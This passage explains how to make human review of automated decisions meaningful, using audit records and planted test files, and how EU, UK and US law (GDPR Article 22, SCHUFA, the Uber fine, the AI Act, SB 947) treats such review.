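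In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Johann Laux draws on democratic theory to ask how to design oversight, given that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives. Democracies limit officials' power and make them answer to others, rather than relying on them to be wise and honest. A bank could apply this by having a second officer recheck a sample of files, rotating reviewers and letting an outside body inspect the records. In-Mind cites Laux's work when it argues that reviewers should be one part of a wider system of risk management, rather than the last defence against every remaining risk.

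Safeguards based on this kind of distrust cost money, and the second officer may have the same blind spots as the first. But they make the organisation responsible for planning for a reviewer's mistakes, so it is harder for managers to act surprised and blame the reviewer.

### Records that make a sign-off checkable

A signature proves only that somebody signed. To find out whether they reviewed the case, an outsider needs records made at the time:

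| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the evidence of a mistake was on the screen | The reviewer may not have read it |
| Time spent | That a reviewer cannot have read the file | Staff may leave a file open without reading it |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree, or a sudden change | A low rate has more than one possible cause |
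| Reasons | Whether the reviewer used facts from the file | Staff may paste in stock phrases |
| Results by group | Gaps that no single file shows | It does not explain the gap |

The bank should store the model's original output separately from the final decision, since otherwise nobody can tell what the officer changed. It should also record who set the caseload and the threshold. If it doesn't, the log covers only the officer's conduct, and an investigator using it will trace the decision only to the officer.

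According to ProPublica, Cigna's scorecards counted the cases each doctor had handled. These counts could show that 1.2 seconds was too short for a review, but not how many denials were wrong. Former Cigna doctors also said the claims marked for denial did not include the patient's race or gender, so anyone looking for gaps between groups would have needed other data.

Someone other than the manager must be able to see the records, such as the data on overrides by race that Green recommends agencies track. That person could be an auditor or a regulator who can act as a forum in Bovens's sense. If only the manager who allowed two minutes per file sees the records, they may change little.

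### Telling a good model from an absent reviewer

Suppose two banks each have officers review 1,000 outputs, and the officers override 10 of them:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 8 | 9 |
| Right outputs overridden | 2 | 1 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 92 |

Bank A has a good model and careful officers. Bank B has a poor model and officers who catch hardly anything. The override rate cannot distinguish them because it combines three unknown quantities:

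override rate = eH + (1 − e)F

As before, e is the model's error rate, H is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and F is the share of correct outputs that they overturn. A target for overrides would not help, because officers could meet it by overturning outputs at random.

A bank can measure H directly by planting files in the queue that it knows the model got wrong, such as an application with a false debt and a letter proving repayment. If each bank plants 50, Bank A's officers should catch about 40 and Bank B's only four or five. The bank can then estimate its model's error rate, e, which is roughly the override rate divided by H if false alarms are rare. This gives 1.25 percent for Bank A and 11 percent for Bank B. Both estimates are slightly too high because they ignore false alarms, but Bank B's model is clearly worse.

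The bank should also plant files with correct outputs, because an officer who overrides everything would catch every planted error. Officers in both banks rarely overturn correct outputs, so measuring F precisely takes many more files.

The test is fair only if the planted files look like real ones and are rare enough not to put officers on alert. The bank must remove them before they affect a real customer. It can also plant the same mistake in otherwise identical files from men and women to see whether officers catch it equally often. But the test measures only how well officers catch the kinds of error the bank thought to plant. Good results with false debts, for instance, don't show that officers would notice an unfair rule.

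If an insurer's doctors never open the file, they would miss a planted claim every time, even one with clear medical evidence in the patient's record. Disciplining them would be unfair if the process did not show them the record. Bank B should likewise find out why its officers miss so much before it blames them. It could give some of them 20 minutes per file instead of two and plant the same errors again. If those officers catch most of the errors, the manager who set the two-minute limit should answer for the misses.

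## What the law requires of human review

If our applicant takes the bank to court, the bank may argue that a loan officer made the decision. In the EU and the UK, some of the strongest protections against automated decisions apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A judge would therefore have to find out what the officer did in those two minutes.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

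The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

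Article 22 is worded as a right, but Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition in principle. A bank that automates its refusals without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

That reading comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, arguing that the lenders made the decisions.

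Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA's software clearly produced the scores automatically, and a refusal of credit is a significant effect. The dispute was over whether a score is a decision. The court held that a score counts as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, as in this case, where a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

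Any other answer would have left a gap, because the lender would have made the decision without being able to explain the score, and SCHUFA could have explained it but would have had no duty to.

The ruling means that the decisive step can come before any reviewer opens the file. Suppose our bank bought its 12 percent score from an agency, and its officers refused every applicant who scored above 10 percent. The agency's score would be an automated decision, even if an officer signed every letter. Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national law on credit scoring provided an exception.

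The court did not specify how often a lender's officers have to agree with a score for the lender to count as drawing "strongly" on it. No single rate would work well, because careful and careless officers can agree with the score equally often.

### The Dutch test of meaningful involvement

European data protection authorities agreed years ago that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority turned this into practical criteria. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), published as a draft for consultation, groups them under four headings:

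| Heading | What the authority looks for | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| People | Reviewers who know the subject, broadly understand the model and can consider facts it leaves out | Software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and nobody checks that the worker was at the dentist |
| Technology and design | A screen that shows enough data, in context and without pushing the reviewer towards one answer | A red risk score suggests fraud before the reviewer has read the file |
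| Process | Enough time, and the power to override in practice | A manager sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it |
| Governance | Training, testing and an organisation that keeps responsibility for the result | An employer expects one reviewer to make up for a badly designed process |

Formal authority to overrule software is not enough if reviewers are discouraged from using it. Staff at Poland's public employment services could correct the profiles that software gave to jobseekers, but they rarely did. Their handbook noted that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether reviewers suffer for disagreeing with the software, although it accepts that an employer has to check the quality of their work.

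The authority sets no minimum time per case, because a decision with small consequences may need less time. It treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. It recommends "mystery shopping", which works like the planted files described earlier. It also suggests mixing in files on people the software did not select, so that reviewers can't assume something is wrong with every file.

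These criteria are guidance, and a court could require more or less, but they still help our applicant. An officer who had two minutes and never reached page nine did not consider all the relevant data, and a bank that allowed so little time would struggle to show that the review was meaningful.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) has also advised the Dutch government on software that selects people for checks, as Amsterdam's Smart Check did. The authority considers such selection lawful without a special law if the agency using it has first investigated and addressed the risk of discrimination, and a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. The agency must also reassess that risk periodically.

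The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives EU institutions more specific suggestions, including a maximum workload per shift, two independent reviewers for high-stakes decisions, and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. After a failure, the institution should look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. The EDPS also warns that a system isn't ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The checklist is meant for self-assessment, so satisfying every item does not prove that an institution has obeyed the law.

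The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final Dutch guidance, confirms that a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Meaningful review therefore removes the affected person's right under that article to state their view and contest the decision. This loss matters most when only that person has evidence of a mistake.

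### What the explanation must contain

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people are entitled to know about an automated decision, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. She asked the agency for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR entitles people to receive.

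The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not have understood either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the outcome, which is similar to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

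A company cannot refuse such a request just by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know.

The Dutch authority published draft guidance on these explanations in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the authority wants an explanation to let people check that the data are accurate and the processing lawful, and then use their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. The authority's research found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

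The GDPR guarantees an explanation of a decision's logic only when the decision is automated. Anyone can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected, whoever made the decision, so our applicant could also get the false debt deleted after a human refusal. But someone who doesn't know that a debt caused the refusal has less reason to look for the error.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In 2020 a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained about Uber to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 171 drivers, according to the EDPB. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier Dutch fines in the same affair: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the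 EU.

The third fine came in August 2026 and concerned accounts that Uber had deactivated between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. It suspended accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. Drivers could not earn money through Uber without an account.

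The Dutch authority found what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It fined the company €824,990,000, which PPC Land calculates was about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover of some €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR would have allowed up to 4 percent, or about €1.78 billion.

Uber says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company also denies ever automating permanent removals for low ratings, which contradicts the authority. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

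That number covers one of the five years and leaves out all the temporary suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many people the software affected. If the other years were similar, though, the number of permanent removals was small for such a large fine, and a court may want to hear why the fine was necessary. Uber has ended the practices the authority objected to and has appealed. There is no final ruling yet. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

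The case doesn't settle how much review would have been enough, because the authority found none. An earlier case comes closer to answering that question. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its staff had been involved, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

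In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, a company could meet the conditions even if a person could have made the decision. This was still a proposal in August 2026, though a separate package on AI that the Commission proposed at the same time became law that year.

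The change would make it easier to argue that a contract requires automation. At present, a regulator can reply that the bank has loan officers who could make the decision, but under the proposal that reply would fail. The bank would still have to offer human intervention on request, so human review would happen after the decision instead of before it, and only for people who ask.

### The EU's AI Act

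By contrast, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover software that helps a person decide as well as software that decides alone. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses, including judging people's creditworthiness, choosing job applicants, dismissing workers and granting public benefits. A listed system can be exempt if it only does minor preparatory work, but not if it profiles people, so a bank can't avoid the rules by calling its credit score "advice".

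Three articles divide up the work of human oversight:

| Article | Who it concerns | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, which develops the system | The system must let reviewers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses it | Reviewers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system on them |
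| 86 | The affected person | A right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police and border authorities.

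The duties mostly concern what reviewers are able to do. A provider can tell reviewers about automation bias, but in the Commission's experiment with bankers and recruiters, a warning about discrimination had little apparent effect. Article 26 requires authority and training but sets no minimum time per case. The "necessary support" it also requires arguably includes time, and a regulator who accepts this could object to the two-minute review on that ground.

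Article 86 helps our applicant more than Article 22 does, because it applies to a decision made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if an officer signed it. The applicant must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives them a right to an explanation, but not to a second review or a new decision.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed rules. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk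 systems, so it probably has little effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers have bought time without fixing this. The delay also leaves affected people without a protection for another 16 months, because until then a bank that uses a model to advise its officers has no duty under Article 26 to give those officers the authority to disagree with it.

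### The UK's new rules and an old duty

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but new UK rules on automated decisions have applied since 5 February 2026. For most kinds of personal data, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It has to tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

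Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, so a person's signature approving a score should not automatically count as meaningful involvement. The UK's data protection regulator is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and collected evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

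Once a human is meaningfully involved, the new safeguards no longer apply, even if the software strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule can fill part of this gap when a public authority makes the decision.

The rule comes from a dispute about schools in the 1970s. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select the pupils in time. He ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace the schools. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer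 it. The education secretary had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

In Huq's view, an official who relies on an AI system must check the facts of the case and also take reasonable steps to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more heavily the authority relies on the output, the more it should know about the system. Amsterdam, for example, learned only from its pilot that its model had become biased against women and was no better than its caseworkers. A British council that adopted such a model without a pilot, and let it largely determine whom to investigate, might breach this duty.

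The test is hard for a claimant to meet. Authorities decide how far to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough when AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because once an authority depends on a system, information about that system becomes essential to a rational decision. Judges may not accept this view of how they should apply the duty. Even if they do, it doesn't help people refused by a private bank. A claimant must also first discover that the authority used AI.

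### California and Colorado

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, will require human review of some decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes its terms, drawing on law firms' summaries. Employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the basis of an automated system. If they rely "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or considers misleading.

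The worker then receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated its output. The worker can ask for a description of the data behind it. An earlier bill would have required employers to tell workers about such systems in advance, but the governor vetoed it in 2025, objecting that it would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

The duty to corroborate demands more than a signature, because the reviewer has to look beyond the score. It may still fail if the other records come from the same system. SmarterArticles cites a letter from Amazon's lawyer saying that the company's software tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without supervisors' input. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. Checking a dismissal against a year of warnings from the same software would corroborate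 very little.

The penalties are small, with a maximum of $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 126 people would owe at most $63,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Only the authorities can enforce the law, so a dismissed worker cannot sue under it.

California also has privacy rules on automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Regulators completed them in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its decision and, with exceptions, let people opt out. But the rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human reviewer can interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

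As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law set a wider test. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, even if a person made it. People who received an unfavourable decision could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

### What happens when an organisation adds a person

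These regimes can be compared by asking what changes when an organisation puts a reviewer between the software and the affected person:

| Rules | Decisions they cover | Effect of adding a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated ones, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | A meaningful review ends the protection, but a token one does not |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Those without meaningful human involvement | The same |
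| California's privacy rules | Those in which technology replaces or substantially replaces a person | A review that meets the three conditions ends the protection |
| AI Act | Those made with a high-risk system, alone or as advice | None, as the duties continue |
| The Tameside duty | Those of UK public authorities | None, and on Huq's argument heavy reliance on AI adds to the duty |
| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based primarily on a system | The law requires the reviewer, and the worker still gets a notice |

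The first three have the same weakness. An organisation can gain legally from adding a reviewer who rarely corrects anything, as long as the review looks meaningful. Regulators usually see the review procedure but not the errors it misses. This is a version of Green's worry that an ineffective safeguard can make a flawed system look acceptable.

Avoiding the rules in this way can take more staff time than following them. Our bank refuses 3,000 applications a week, so a token two-minute review of each would take 100 hours. If the bank automated the refusals under a valid exception and 5 percent of the applicants asked for human intervention, proper 20-minute reviews for those 150 people would take 50 hours. The token review takes twice as long and probably helps fewer people. The bank might still prefer it, because it would not have to defend an exception or explain its model's logic.

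Rules that also cover assisted decisions remove this temptation but can cover too many decisions. If every decision that involved software required a notice, an explanation and an appeal, a manager who sorted applicants in a spreadsheet might owe each applicant all three. Lawmakers therefore need a threshold for how much the software must influence a decision. "Primarily" and "substantial factor" set a lower threshold than "solely", but an employer can still claim that a score was only one consideration among many, and the worker will rarely have the records to disprove it. The AI Act avoids much of this argument by listing uses, such as credit scoring, in which the duties apply however much the reviewer relied on the system.

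EU law has closed the gap for some loans. Under the 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for human intervention when a credit check involves automated processing of their data. They can get an explanation, state their view and request a review of the decision, even if a loan officer made it. The directive does not cover loans for buying a home, so our applicant, who wanted to buy a flat, cannot use it.
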